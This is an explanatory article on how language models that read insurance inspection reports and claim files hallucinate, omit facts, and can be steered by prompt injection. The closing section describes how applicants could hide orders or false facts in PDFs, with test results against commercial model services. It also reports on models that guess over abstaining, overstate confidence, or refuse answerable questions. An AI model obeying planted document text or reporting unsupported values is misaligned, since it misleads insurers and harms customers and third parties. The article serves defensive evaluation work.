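# Hallucination and Prompt Injection When Language Models Read Insurance Documents

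## How insurers use language models to read inspection reports and claim files

Insurers rely largely on documents written by other people to set premiums, set aside money for open claims and decide which claims to pay. For most of the industry's history, an employee read those documents and typed the relevant facts into a system. Since about 2023, insurers have been giving part of that reading to generative language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which produce text in reply to a written request. The model receives an inspection report or a claim file and a list of items to fill in, called fields, such as the year of the roof or the number of prior water losses. An extraction pipeline is the series of steps that turns a submitted document into completed fields, and the fields into a decision.

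Such a pipeline can go wrong while its output looks normal. A hallucination is a value or statement that the model presents as coming from the document but that the document does not support. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) describes it as text that can be grammatically convincing while inventing facts absent from the source. An omission is a relevant fact that is in the document but missing from the output. Prompt injection is text that someone places in material the model reads in order to change the output in their favour. The text may give the model an order (instruction injection) or plant a false or hidden fact without giving an order (data injection). Hallucinations and omissions can occur without anyone intending them, but injection requires a writer with a motive, so the risk of injection depends partly on who writes the documents.

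### The documents and their authors

| Document | What it contains | Who usually writes it | Who gains from a favourable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection report | Construction, condition and fire protection of a property, often with photographs and recommendations | The insurer's own surveyor, or an inspection firm working for the insurer, the broker or the applicant | The applicant, through a lower premium or an offer of cover at all |
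| Loss history, or "loss run" | One line per past claim: date, cause, amount paid, amount still in reserve, open or closed | The previous insurer; a broker may retype it into a spreadsheet | The applicant and the broker, from fewer and smaller losses |
| Adjuster notes | Dated entries on calls, site visits, coverage questions and cost estimates | The insurer's adjuster, or an independent adjuster working for the insurer | The adjuster seldom has a direct stake, but the people whose words the notes repeat often do |
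| Claim narrative | Free text on how a loss happened, what it damaged and how the parties handled it | The claimant, a lawyer, a repair contractor or an adjuster | The claimant, through a larger or faster payment; the contractor, through the repair bill |

Blier-Wong suggests that a model could extract roof age, construction material and occupancy from an inspection report or underwriting application, and injury type, treatment status and the stage of any litigation from a claim description. A claimant's account of pain, a doctor's diagnosis and an adjuster's assessment of the injury are different kinds of evidence, even when they use the same words. An insurer that records all of them as a confirmed diagnosis can no longer tell whether a clinician verified anything.

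A document's named author is only a rough guide to motive, because a neutral author's document can contain text from an interested party. A loss run comes from the previous insurer, which has little reason to flatter its former customer, but it often reaches the new insurer through the broker. An adjuster's note may contain a pasted email from the contractor who wants the repair job. Most of these writers are honest, but the possibility of biased text in such documents matters to anyone testing a pipeline.

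### A fictional bakery

In this invented example, a bakery with a main building and an annex seeks property cover at a premium of $40,000. The inspection report records sprinklers in the main building, but the inspector did not enter the annex. The owner replaced the roof in 2009, and the report does not give the age of the electrical panel. The claim file records a pipe leak in 2021, for which the insurer paid $48,200, and includes a later note about the same leak. It also records an oven fire in 2023, a claim the insurer closed without payment.

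| Field | What the documents support | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main building sprinklers | The report records them | Yes |
| Annex sprinklers | The inspector did not enter the annex | Unknown |
| Roof year | The report gives the year of replacement | 2009 |
| Electrical panel year | The report gives no age | Not stated |
| Prior water losses | Two entries describe one leak | 1 |
| Amount paid on water losses | One payment on the 2021 leak | $48,200 |

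Suppose the insurer takes 15% off the premium, or $6,000 a year, when sprinklers protect both buildings. That discount depends on the annex, which the inspector never saw. "Unknown" is also different from "no" here, because nothing in the report suggests that the annex lacks sprinklers. A model abstains when it answers "unclear" or "not stated" instead of supplying a value, and abstention is the only correct response for two of the six fields.

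### From submitted file to decision

Vendors divide the work differently, but the sequence is broadly similar. Swiss Re's *Get claims smart*, which covers life and health claims, describes software that digitises, cleans and classifies incoming documents, then structures their contents. In the bakery's case, it takes six steps to get from the documents to the premium.

The first is file intake. Documents arrive as email attachments, portal uploads, scans, spreadsheets and phone photographs, and one PDF may hold an application, a survey and ten years of losses. The pipeline has to identify each item and match it to the right customer. A single corporate loss can involve hundreds or thousands of documents, according to Swiss Re's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims*. If an attachment is lost at this point or filed under another customer, careful reading at later stages will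 not repair the omission.

The next step is text extraction. A PDF made on a computer usually contains its text as characters, which software can copy. A scan is an image, so optical character recognition has to infer the letters from their shapes. Both methods can introduce errors, such as running table columns together, separating a tick from its box, or reading a handwritten 2009 as 2004. The extracted text can therefore differ from the rendered page that a person sees. Allianz, whose Insurance Copilot reads motor and property claim files, says scanned documents in health claims are a challenge it is still working on. Some pipelines instead give the model an image of the page, so the model itself has to read the characters.

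The pipeline then assembles the prompt, the text that the model receives. It typically contains the instructions, the list of fields with their definitions and permitted values, the required answer format, and the text of the document. For the bakery, the annex field might allow "yes", "no" or "unknown", and the panel field a four-digit year or "not stated". The permitted values limit what the model can report, so if the panel field accepted only a year, the model could not give the correct answer, "not stated". Blier-Wong advises defining the fields before extraction starts, so that the same wording is interpreted the same way from one claim to the next. Prompt injection exploits the fact that the instructions and the document reach the model as one run of text.

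The model replies with field names and values in a structured format that other software can read. A careful prompt also asks for the source passage that supports each value. Conventional software can check the format of the answer and will reject a panel year of "old", but it will accept a panel year of 2009, even though that year belongs to the roof in the bakery's report. Running the request again may not show which value is correct, because text generation can produce different answers to the same request, as Blier-Wong points out.

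The step of combining information across documents is easy to overlook. No page in the bakery's file records that there was only one water loss, so a person or a program has to compare the entries and recognise that the 2021 leak and the later note describe the same event. A pipeline that counts them separately reports two water losses and, if the note repeats the payment, a total of $96,400 instead of $48,200, even if the model read every page correctly. This step also has to resolve conflicts, such as when an application form lists sprinklers throughout but an inspector saw them in only one building.

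In the last step, the insurer's staff and systems use the fields. A pricing model takes the sprinkler and roof values, an underwriter looks at the loss count, a payment system compares an invoice with the policy, and a fraud team receives the files that look odd. For reserving, which means estimating what open claims will still cost, Blier-Wong gives the example of an adjuster who notes a worsening injury months before the payments rise. A model that turns the note into a field would let the insurer raise its estimate earlier, unless the adjuster's own estimate already reflects the change.

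Some designs limit the model to one intermediate task and keep it out of the later financial modelling. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*. They trained a model on historical warranty claims to read a customer's complaint and its cause and write a structured corrective action. In about 80% of the cases they evaluated, the output nearly matched the action on record. A narrow task like this is easier to supervise and check, but a wrong corrective action can still become an input to later steps.

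### Why a wrong field does more harm than a wrong chat answer

When a language model's answer is stored in a database field, the field doesn't show that a model produced it or keep any hesitation in its wording. Someone using a chatbot knows where the reply came from and can doubt it, ask again or look the matter up. Once the bakery's record reads "annex sprinklers: yes", the pricing system applies the $6,000 credit, and the entry looks exactly like one that an engineer confirmed on site. The underwriter who handles the renewal a year later sees a tidy record and has little reason to open the report. The insurer may also use the same value to estimate how much it could lose in one fire, and include it in the data it shows to its own reinsurers.

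Having a person make the final decision helps less than one might expect if that person starts from the machine's account. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, launched in Australia in July 2025 for claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in a power cut. It uses seven software agents. Among them, one checks the coverage, one checks that the weather matches the claim, one looks for fraud, and an audit agent summarizes the others' decisions for a person, who decides on payment. The process takes less than five minutes from filing to that final review. This seems sensible for small food claims, but with a commercial property file, the person would be approving a summary of fields in which an error reads as smoothly as a correct entry.

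The errors that go uncorrected are also likely to favor applicants. An applicant who loses a credit through a misreading will probably complain, and somebody will open the report, but one who gains $6,000 has no reason to mention it and may not know. An insurer that relied only on complaints would therefore miss many of the errors that cost it money, at least until a claim, such as one for a fire in the annex, exposed them.

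Clerks misread reports too, and insurers were pricing buildings on mistyped data long before language models existed. Language models differ partly in scale, because an insurer may use one prompt to read every submission, and a field definition that encourages guessing will do so thousands of times. Blier-Wong recommends that insurers keep the source, the model version and the validation results so that they can trace a change in an estimate to a change in its inputs. Without that record, an insurer that discovers one invented panel year cannot quickly find the others.

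### How far insurers have gone

The broadest evidence is a survey of 347 insurers in 25 countries, published on 2 February 2026 by the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, an EU supervisory body (EIOPA, 2026). Nearly two-thirds of the insurers were already using generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Back-end tools made up 64% of the reported uses. That category includes data extraction from invoices, audio recordings and medical reports, but also coding assistants and software that drafts emails, so the 64% does not measure how many insurers extract fields from documents.

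DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that 65% of the insurers surveyed had adopted generative AI and another 23% planned to within three years. Of 957 reported uses, only 84 were agentic, meaning systems that carry out several steps with some independence. iason's *EIOPA Survey on Generative AI Shows Swift But Cautious Adoption* (2026) estimates that the respondents represent about 80% of the EU's gross written premiums. Lehtmets (2026), in *InsurTech4Good.com Weekly Newsletter*, points out that the answers date from summer 2025, so the figures have probably changed since. By July 2026, the trade press was treating document extraction as done. Urosevic (2026), in *Document extraction was the easy AI win*, reported industry leaders as saying that the "low-hanging fruit" had already delivered returns and that revenue growth was the harder test.

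Some insurers are well past the trial stage. Swiss Re's corporate insurance arm, which handles more than 40,000 claims a year, has used a tool named ClaimsGenAI since mid-2024. The tool sorts incoming claim documents, scans them for useful data and organises the results for claims handlers, but people still make the decisions. Swiss Re says that in its first year the tool raised over 1,000 alerts for potential irregularities and found hundreds of cases that handlers had not spotted in which a third party might owe money for the loss.

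For underwriting, Swiss Re chose a generative AI platform called mea for its corporate business in July 2023. In the partnership's second year, Insurance Business' *Swiss Re expands partnership with GenAI platform mea for P&C reinsurance* reported that the company valued mea's ability to process loss runs and schedules of property values from spreadsheets and PDFs. Gallin (2026), in *Swiss Re CEO says AI is core to Group strategy*, reports that the company's facultative reinsurance business, which covers individual risks one at a time, receives more than 100,000 submissions a year in different formats, too many to handle manually. The chief executive, Andreas Berger, expects AI to analyse each one and pick out the most attractive. Under that plan, a misread field could affect whether an underwriter looks at a submission at all, as well as its price.

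Allianz started its Insurance Copilot in 2024 with motor claims in Austria and later extended it to property. The tool summarises a claim, compares it with invoices and incident descriptions, and flags discrepancies. The claims handler is supposed to verify the information against the documents before making the final decision.

The company's German pet insurance goes further, with 49.7% of claims processed fully automatically in 2025, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Character recognition extracts details from uploaded documents such as invoices. AI models then validate key fields, such as the invoice date and policy number, and compare them with policy data. Cases the system flags as uncertain go to a person. Allianz does not specify that these models are generative, so the figure is better evidence of how readily an insurer will pay on extracted fields than of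 how well language models read. The routing rule also catches an error only when the system flags the case as uncertain, and a system can produce a hallucinated value without doing so.

Insurers are aware of the danger of hallucination, which EIOPA's respondents cited more often than any other risk, including cybersecurity and data protection. In S&P Global's *Global Reinsurance Sector View 2026*, 75% of the reinsurers surveyed named false information from AI among the most significant risks, though the survey's percentages are consistent with as few as eight respondents. US state regulators have also begun to examine the risk and are piloting an evaluation tool in 12 states, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*. The companies' own accounts of ClaimsGenAI, Nemo, the Copilot and the pet insurance system give processing times, alert counts and savings,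 but not the share of extracted fields that were wrong.

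## How a model comes to report facts that are not in the document

Even if insurers published the share of extracted fields that were wrong, a tester would need much more than that one percentage, because an invented panel year, a leak counted twice and a missing fire claim have different causes. A change that prevents one of these errors can leave the others unchanged or make them more common. For example, a model that abstains more readily will invent fewer panel years, but it will probably also leave out more facts that are in the report.

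### Eight errors in one file

The table uses the bakery's documents to illustrate eight kinds of error. To cover all eight, suppose the file also mentions the sprinkler pipes, the floor area, a stained ceiling and a plumber.

| Kind of error | What the file contains | What the pipeline reports |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | No age for the electrical panel | Panel year: 2009 |
| Finding stretched too far | Sprinklers in the main building; the inspector did not enter the annex | Annex sprinklers: yes |
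| One event counted twice | A pipe leak in 2021 and a later note about it | Prior water losses: 2 |
| Lost negation | "No corrosion on sprinkler pipes" | Sprinkler pipes: corroded |
| Wrong date or unit | Floor area of 400 square metres | Floor area: 400 square feet |
| Wording made more severe | "Slight staining on storeroom ceiling" | Ceiling: water damage |
| Allegation recorded as fact | The owner blames a plumber's faulty joint for the leak | Cause of leak: defective workmanship |
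| Omission | An oven fire in 2023, closed without payment | Prior fire losses: none |

These errors can cost the insurer, the customer or a third party money. The unit error records the building at less than a tenth of its real size, so the insurer would greatly underestimate the loss from a fire. The stained ceiling error might make the bakery pay more because of damage that nobody found. The plumber isn't a party to the insurance, but a claims handler who reads "defective workmanship" may send him a demand for $48,200. Blier-Wong's warning against recording a claimant's account of pain as a diagnosis also applies to accounts of what caused a loss.

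*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026) follows Huang and colleagues in dividing hallucinations into factuality errors, which conflict with what one can verify about the world, and faithfulness errors, which involve the supplied text or instructions. Extraction is mainly a matter of faithfulness. If an electrician opened the bakery's panel and found a 2009 label inside, the year the model reported would be true, but it would still be a hallucination because nothing in the file supports it. If the inspector wrote down the wrong roof year and the model copied it, the model read the report correctly.

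A 2026 post on Burning Cost, an insurance pricing blog, describes language models as reliable at extracting a defined set of fields from property surveys, but lists three weak spots: ambiguous or contradictory passages, numerical estimates buried in narrative, and technical findings that take expertise to interpret. The post gives no measurements, but the list is plausible. For example, a surveyor's 2025 estimate that a roof is "approximately 40 years old" becomes 1985 in a field that accepts only a year, and then looks like a recorded installation date. A model may also omit early sulphate attack in the mortar, which is a structural concern, because the wording doesn't sound alarming.

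### Why the model fills a gap with likely text

A language model writes its answer one token, or small piece of text, at a time. It chooses each token according to how likely it is to follow the text so far, which in extraction includes the document. If the report gives 2009 as the year of the roof replacement, "2009" is by far the most likely entry for the roof year. The model still assigns some probability to every plausible year when the report doesn't mention the panel's age, and "2009" may be the most likely because it appears elsewhere on the page. The model has no separate step for checking whether the report gives the panel's age. It answers "not stated" only if its training and the prompt have made that answer likely enough.

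Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech have given this tendency a mathematical form. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them: any statement above a certain probability counts as valid. They then prove that

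err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of statements it sorts wrongly in the "is it valid" test. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies. The last two terms are often small, so the model's rate of generating errors is often at least roughly twice its rate of misjudging statements.

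The result matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, and a random guess would be wrong 364 times out of 365. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after initial training should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model at that stage should get at least about 20% wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

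The age of the bakery's panel is as arbitrary as a birthday, and it probably appears nowhere in the training data. The theorem concerns recall from memory, so we can't use it to predict how often a model will invent a panel year while reading a report. But it does suggest that when the report omits the year, the model has a general sense of what panel years look like to draw on.

A model can also misreport text that is in its input. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. The correct answer is one. The task is hard partly because the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, counted the letters reliably. More documents would not help with this kind of error, since the model already had all the information it needed.

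### Why a guess can score better than "not stated"

Developers train models further after initial training, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

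*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, shows how misleading accuracy scores can be. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

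They also tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy.

They propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which answering is worthwhile. A wrong answer loses 3 points at a threshold of 75% and 9 points at 90%.

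For the bakery, the insurer can calculate the threshold from what each outcome costs. Suppose a wrong "yes" for the annex sprinklers costs the insurer the $6,000 discount, while "unknown" leads to a $150 follow-up visit. Answering "yes" without a visit is worthwhile only if the chance of being wrong is below 150/6,000, or 2.5%. The model would therefore need to be more than 97.5% sure. The matching penalty for a wrong answer is 39 points, whereas a conventional accuracy score sets it at zero.

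Others accept the argument about scoring but consider it incomplete. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so models learn to sound certain. It also holds that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination under any scoring system. Burning Cost calls hallucination intrinsic to this type of model. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would be useless.

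The disagreement matters less for extraction than for general knowledge. The model only has to recognise that the report doesn't give the age of the bakery's panel, and doesn't need to know the age itself. In principle, a model can do this correctly every time, whatever the limits on what it can memorise.

The incentive to guess is also easier to remove in this setting. In a set of inspection reports with known answers, "not stated" can be the correct answer for a field, so an ordinary accuracy score rewards it. This works only if the set includes enough fields that the reports leave out. An insurer that tested its pipeline on reports that all gave a panel year would favour the model that always supplies one. It is also unclear how much of current models' hallucination is due to scoring, because the *Nature* experiment shows which method a given score would favour but did not involve retraining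 any model under a different score.

### How the form and the file add errors

A form can force a model to invent an answer, for example when a panel field accepts only a year. Less obviously, a field can presuppose a fact, as "date of last annex sprinkler test" presupposes that the annex has sprinklers. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models decline to answer from flawed material, separates such false premises from missing information. It has another category for mismatched detail, such as a question about a whole city when the text covers two of its residents. The bakery's sprinkler discount has the same mismatch because it depends on both buildings.

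Researchers who extract data from medical studies have already met these problems. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a review of work up to 2024, reports that models tended to invent content when information was missing or only implied, and when the text contained numbers or complex descriptions. Some made up the number of participants in a study. Models trained specifically on randomised trials reported details that a trial would have contained, even when the paper described another kind of study. Similarly, a model that an insurer trained on full engineering surveys could invent survey details when given a two-page summary of a visit.

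Allowing a model to abstain helps, but how much it helps depends on the model. In a 50-item test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), telling GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to abstain when the evidence was inadequate reduced invented answers to 0%. Both models also declined to answer 10% of the questions they could have answered. With so few items, the true rate of invented answers could still be several percent.

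A much larger test found wide differences between models. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 made-up species names and explicitly allowed the answer "NA". In 33.6% of 11,399 responses, the model assigned the non-existent species to a category anyway. The rate ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for the small model Llama 3.2 3B. The questions tested memory and involved no documents, so the rates don't carry over to inspection reports. But an insurer that changes models has good reason to check whether its "not stated" option still works.

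A long claim file may mention several losses, each with its own date, amount and list of people, and the model has to match each detail to the right loss. If an adjuster's note on the bakery's oven fire mentions the earlier leak in passing, the model may attach the leak's $48,200 to the fire. This error is harder to notice than an invented amount because the number appears in the file. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* that they have not yet solved the tendency to lose facts in the middle of inputs longer than 128,000 tokens.

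Conflicting notes add to the risk because a summary tends to hide the conflict. Burning Cost gives the example of a loss adjuster's report with ambiguous language on whether the policy covers the damage. A model that summarises it may produce a clear, authoritative paragraph giving an answer the documents don't support. A handler who acts on the summary without opening the report may refuse a valid claim.

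Sometimes the text is already wrong when it reaches the model. Suppose the bakery's loss run has one column for amounts paid and another for reserves, and the row for the oven fire has a blank under "paid" and an old reserve of $12,000. If the extraction software drops the blank cell, the $12,000 moves left into the "paid" column. The model then reports $12,000 paid on the fire, which matches its input. Anyone who checks that value against the extracted text will find the same error there, so they have to look at the rendered page to catch it.

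Extracting text from insurance documents is difficult even when they are not scans. For *InsQABench*, Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a set of questions on Chinese insurance, including policy clauses that averaged five pages and ran to 66 at most. They used a commercial tool to extract the text from the PDFs but still had to write their own rules to capture complex clauses accurately.

### Correct readings and a wrong total

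In an error of combination, the pipeline reads every document correctly but still gives the wrong answer, such as by counting the bakery's leak twice. A shared claim number would show that two entries describe the same event, but a note may have only its own date and a phrase such as "the water damage". A pipeline that merges entries on too little evidence can also make the opposite mistake and count two real leaks as one.

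The bakery's application and inspection report might disagree about the sprinklers, and the pipeline needs a rule for choosing between documents when that happens. Choosing the most recent document favours whichever party wrote last, and choosing the most complete answer favours the applicant, because an application form usually has an entry in every box.

To find out which kind of error occurred, a tester can run each document through the pipeline separately. If the separate results are right and the merged one is wrong, a model that reads better won't fix the problem. Many pipelines merge records with ordinary software instead of a language model, and the resulting errors look the same in the final field as facts a model invented.

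Some evidence suggests that models cope worse with several documents than with one. Muhamed and colleagues took questions that leading models could answer from the supplied text, then altered the questions or the text so that most versions no longer had a reliable answer, for example by removing a fact or adding a contradiction. When the supplied text was short, the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, correctly refused 73.0% of the time. With several documents, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, correctly refused 47.4% of the time, and Claude 4 Sonnet 36.1%.

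These figures probably understate how well a model would do for an insurer. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also gave the right reason, such as "contradictory" instead of "missing", but the bakery's underwriter would accept "unclear". The single-document and multi-document questions also came from different collections, so the number of documents may not explain the whole drop.

### What anyone has measured

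Burning Cost says that nobody has published hallucination rates for inspection reports and claim narratives, whether for extracting fields from surveys, summarising claims or interpreting cover. It describes GPT-4o's rate on clear, well-structured documents as very low but gives no figure. Ding and colleagues assembled questions on insurance knowledge, company data and policy clauses, but answering these is a different reading task from finding the age of a roof in a survey.

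Medical incident records are a closer comparison because, like claim files, they describe what went wrong and why. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* tested four models on root-cause analysis, or working out why an incident happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fabricated or inaccurate information in 11% of cases, Grok 3 in 29%, GPT-4o in 32% and o3 in 61%. The first three did not differ from one another by a statistically significant amount, but o3 did significantly worse than each of them.

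A model has more room to go beyond the record when it analyzes causes than when it fills in a field for the roof year, so 11% or 61% would be a poor estimate for simple extraction. The definition also includes inaccuracies of any kind. The result is more relevant to free-text claims work, such as summarizing how a loss happened and who was to blame.

A model that rarely invents facts may also refuse many questions it could answer. In the single-document part of RefusalBench, GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. An extraction pipeline with that record would send most of its work back to people. The two rates are informative only together, so a vendor that quotes just one has given an incomplete result.

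The marking method also affects the scores. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that an answer may fail an exact match because the list of accepted answers is incomplete. If the key for the bakery's roof lists only "2009" and the model writes "replaced in 2009", a strict program marks the answer wrong even though the model hallucinated nothing.

### An insurance model with a claimed rate of 0.6%

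Zhu and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group report a much lower hallucination rate for INS-S1, a family of models they trained on material that includes insurance textbooks, regulations and customer dialogues. The version with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 0.6%, which they call "record-low", compared with 2.8% for Qwen3-32B, the general model it was built on. The scores come from HHEM, an automatic checker by the software company Vectara that assesses whether a source document fully supports a model's summary of it.

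The same checker, HHEM, supplied part of the reward during training, which weakens the result considerably. Zhu and colleagues report that the model at first copied its source word for word, which passed HHEM's check. After they penalised copying, it mixed Chinese and English, which the test for copying missed. After they penalised that, it fell into repetitive sentence patterns, which they then penalised too. A model trained this way should do well on HHEM but might do less well on a checker that played no part in its training. The 0.6% also remains a developer's own unverified figure.

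The results were worse in their trial with real customer questions, a blind comparison of insurance assistants. The larger INS-S1 model had a factuality rate of 92.47%, against 89.58% for a general model that the company had also adapted to the business. About 7.5% of INS-S1's answers were therefore not counted as factual, more than ten times the headline rate. The two figures come from different versions of the model and different tasks, so both can be accurate, but the 7.5% figure is a better starting point for an insurer deciding what to expect in use.

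Zhu and colleagues trained a smaller model on examples of several document tasks, including some where the right response was to refuse for lack of evidence, and its factuality score rose from 74.80 to 88.42. Gains on insurance judgement were smaller. With the larger of two computing budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 77.5% on claims reasoning, compared with 71.5% for the general model, and 69.05% on underwriting reasoning, compared with 66.67%. Their benchmark of 39,166 items includes extracting the names of medical conditions and procedures, but none of its listed tasks covers property inspection reports.

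### What newer models have and have not fixed

Newer models seem to invent less, at least when they answer from memory. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) claims significantly fewer hallucinations for GPT-5, though that is the developer's own assessment. The test with made-up species gives some independent support. GPT-5 correctly treated 97.5% of the names as unknown, and Grok 4 did so for 96.0%.

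The evidence for documents is less clear. Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models and found that neither greater size nor longer reasoning made them better at refusing when the supplied text was inadequate. In the radiation oncology study, o3, a model built to reason at length, had almost twice the hallucination rate of the older GPT-4o. Training did improve refusal, which fits Ant Group's experience. The general-purpose models in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better, but an insurer would have to measure that on its own documents.

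A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. When Muhamed and colleagues asked models how sure they were, the models gave the highest possible confidence in more than 73% of responses, although their accuracy was only between 40% and 69%. With models like these, an insurer that has a person check only low-confidence fields would miss many of the errors.

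## How text in a submitted document can steer the model

An applicant or claimant who suspects that a model will read a file can also try to cause an error on purpose by adding text intended for the model. This requires no access to the insurer's computers. The bakery's owner would only need to add a sentence to a PDF and submit it as usual.

### Why a model may obey a document

A language model receives the insurer's instructions, the list of fields and the text of the inspection report as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts its answer from all of them together. Ordinary software, by contrast, keeps commands apart from data, so typing the word "delete" into a spreadsheet cell doesn't delete anything. Ward (2026), in *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines*, describes the model's input as a single undivided stream in which hidden text looks like more instructions.

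Developers add markers to show where a document begins, and they train models to give priority to instructions from the company running the system. But the markers are more tokens in the same stream, and the training only makes a model less likely to follow instructions in the document. A rule to ignore every instruction in a document wouldn't work either, because legitimate documents contain instructions that matter. If an adjuster writes that the first repair estimate was wrong and that readers should use the second, a model that ignored this would report the wrong amount.

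Hiding text for software to read is older than language models. About 25 years ago, website owners put white words on white pages to rank higher in search results, according to Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*. In 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described the equivalent for language models in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They called it indirect prompt injection, where "indirect" means that the attacker never types anything into the system. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, credit that work with showing that outsiders can steer a system through the web pages, emails or documents it reads. By July 2025, Nikkei Asia had found hidden requests for positive reviews in draft papers from researchers at 14 institutions, aimed at referees who had chatbots read the papers for them.

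### A hidden order and a hidden fact

Suppose the bakery's owner hides an order in the inspection report telling the model to rate the risk favourably. The model can't follow this order directly, because the pipeline extracts six specific fields and none of them is a rating. It would have to choose wrong answers for those fields that make the risk look better, against the insurer's instructions. It might also reply in the wrong format, which conventional software would reject. The order could do more harm in a pipeline where the model also produces a risk score or an overall summary.

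Now suppose the hidden text is a plain sentence saying that the annex has sprinklers. The insurer asked about this, so the model can return "yes", which is a permitted value, and cite the sentence as its source. A checker that compares the answer with the extracted text will find a match, and the bakery gets its $6,000 discount. A model that never follows instructions in documents could still make this mistake. The only sign of a problem in the text is the inspector's visible statement that he did not enter the annex, which a careful model might treat as a conflict.

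The order is an instruction injection and the sentence is a data injection. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use this distinction to classify hidden text in job applications in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They suggest that planted facts work more reliably than orders when software turns a document into fields, because an order may get lost in the conversion while a false qualification is copied into the record. They did not test this hypothesis, but it would apply to the bakery's pipeline, which also turns documents into fields.

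Some text falls between the two. Zhang and colleagues count a false statement that a candidate has already passed a stage as an instruction injection, because its purpose is to make the model treat the task as finished. The equivalent in a claim file would be a line in a contractor's invoice that gives no explicit order but claims the adjuster has approved the invoice.

Planted text can also be visible. A broker might combine a cover note and the inspection report in one PDF, and the note might say that sprinklers protect both buildings. If that is false, it is ordinary misrepresentation, and an underwriter who reads the page can question it. The new danger is that the pipeline may record the broker's claim as the inspector's finding, so nobody knows to question it.

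### How one PDF can have two readings

A PDF contains instructions for drawing shapes on a page. It can also record separately which characters those shapes stand for, so that people can search the text, copy it or have it read aloud. The PDF standard does not require the two to agree. The standard predates language models, and at that time a mismatch mostly meant a failed search or a garbled copy. Liu and Ming group the resulting gaps into four classes.

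| Class of gap | Why the page and the extracted text differ | Possible effect on the bakery's file |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | The file declares a text for a passage that differs from the letters on the page, and the software uses the declared text | The page shows a 1989 roof, and the model receives 2009 |
| Hidden text | The file contains text that a viewer does not display, or displays so that nobody can see it | The model receives a sentence about annex sprinklers that no person sees |
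| Reading order | Every word is visible, but the software collects the words in a different order | The $48,200 paid on the leak ends up beside the oven fire |
| Font decoding | Information about the characters is missing or unusual, so the software has to guess | Characters in a claim number change places |

A search for hidden text would find nothing in three of these classes, because everything in the file that should be visible is visible.

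Liu and Ming built 25 examples across the four classes and tested them on 16 PDF-processing programs and seven commercial model services, using the versions available in March 2026. Every example caused a mismatch in at least one program. All seven services gave the planted content for some examples, ranging from 12 of the 25 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. The planted text consisted of harmless false claims and wrong answers and contained no instructions. When Liu and Ming removed the gaps from the same documents, none of 1,260 runs produced the planted content.

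An example counted as successful if it worked at least once in ten attempts, but in 161 of the 169 successful combinations of gap, task and service, it worked at least eight times. The documents were one page long and written for the experiment, so the results don't show how often a real submission would mislead a model. One of the two tasks was to return only a short answer from the document, which is close to what an extraction pipeline does.

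The software that prepares the PDF seems to affect vulnerability more than the model does. Three Anthropic models of different sizes were vulnerable to the same 15 examples. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 through OpenAI's service and 17 through Microsoft's Azure. An insurer can therefore change its exposure by using the same model through a different service, and switching to a better model may not reduce that exposure.

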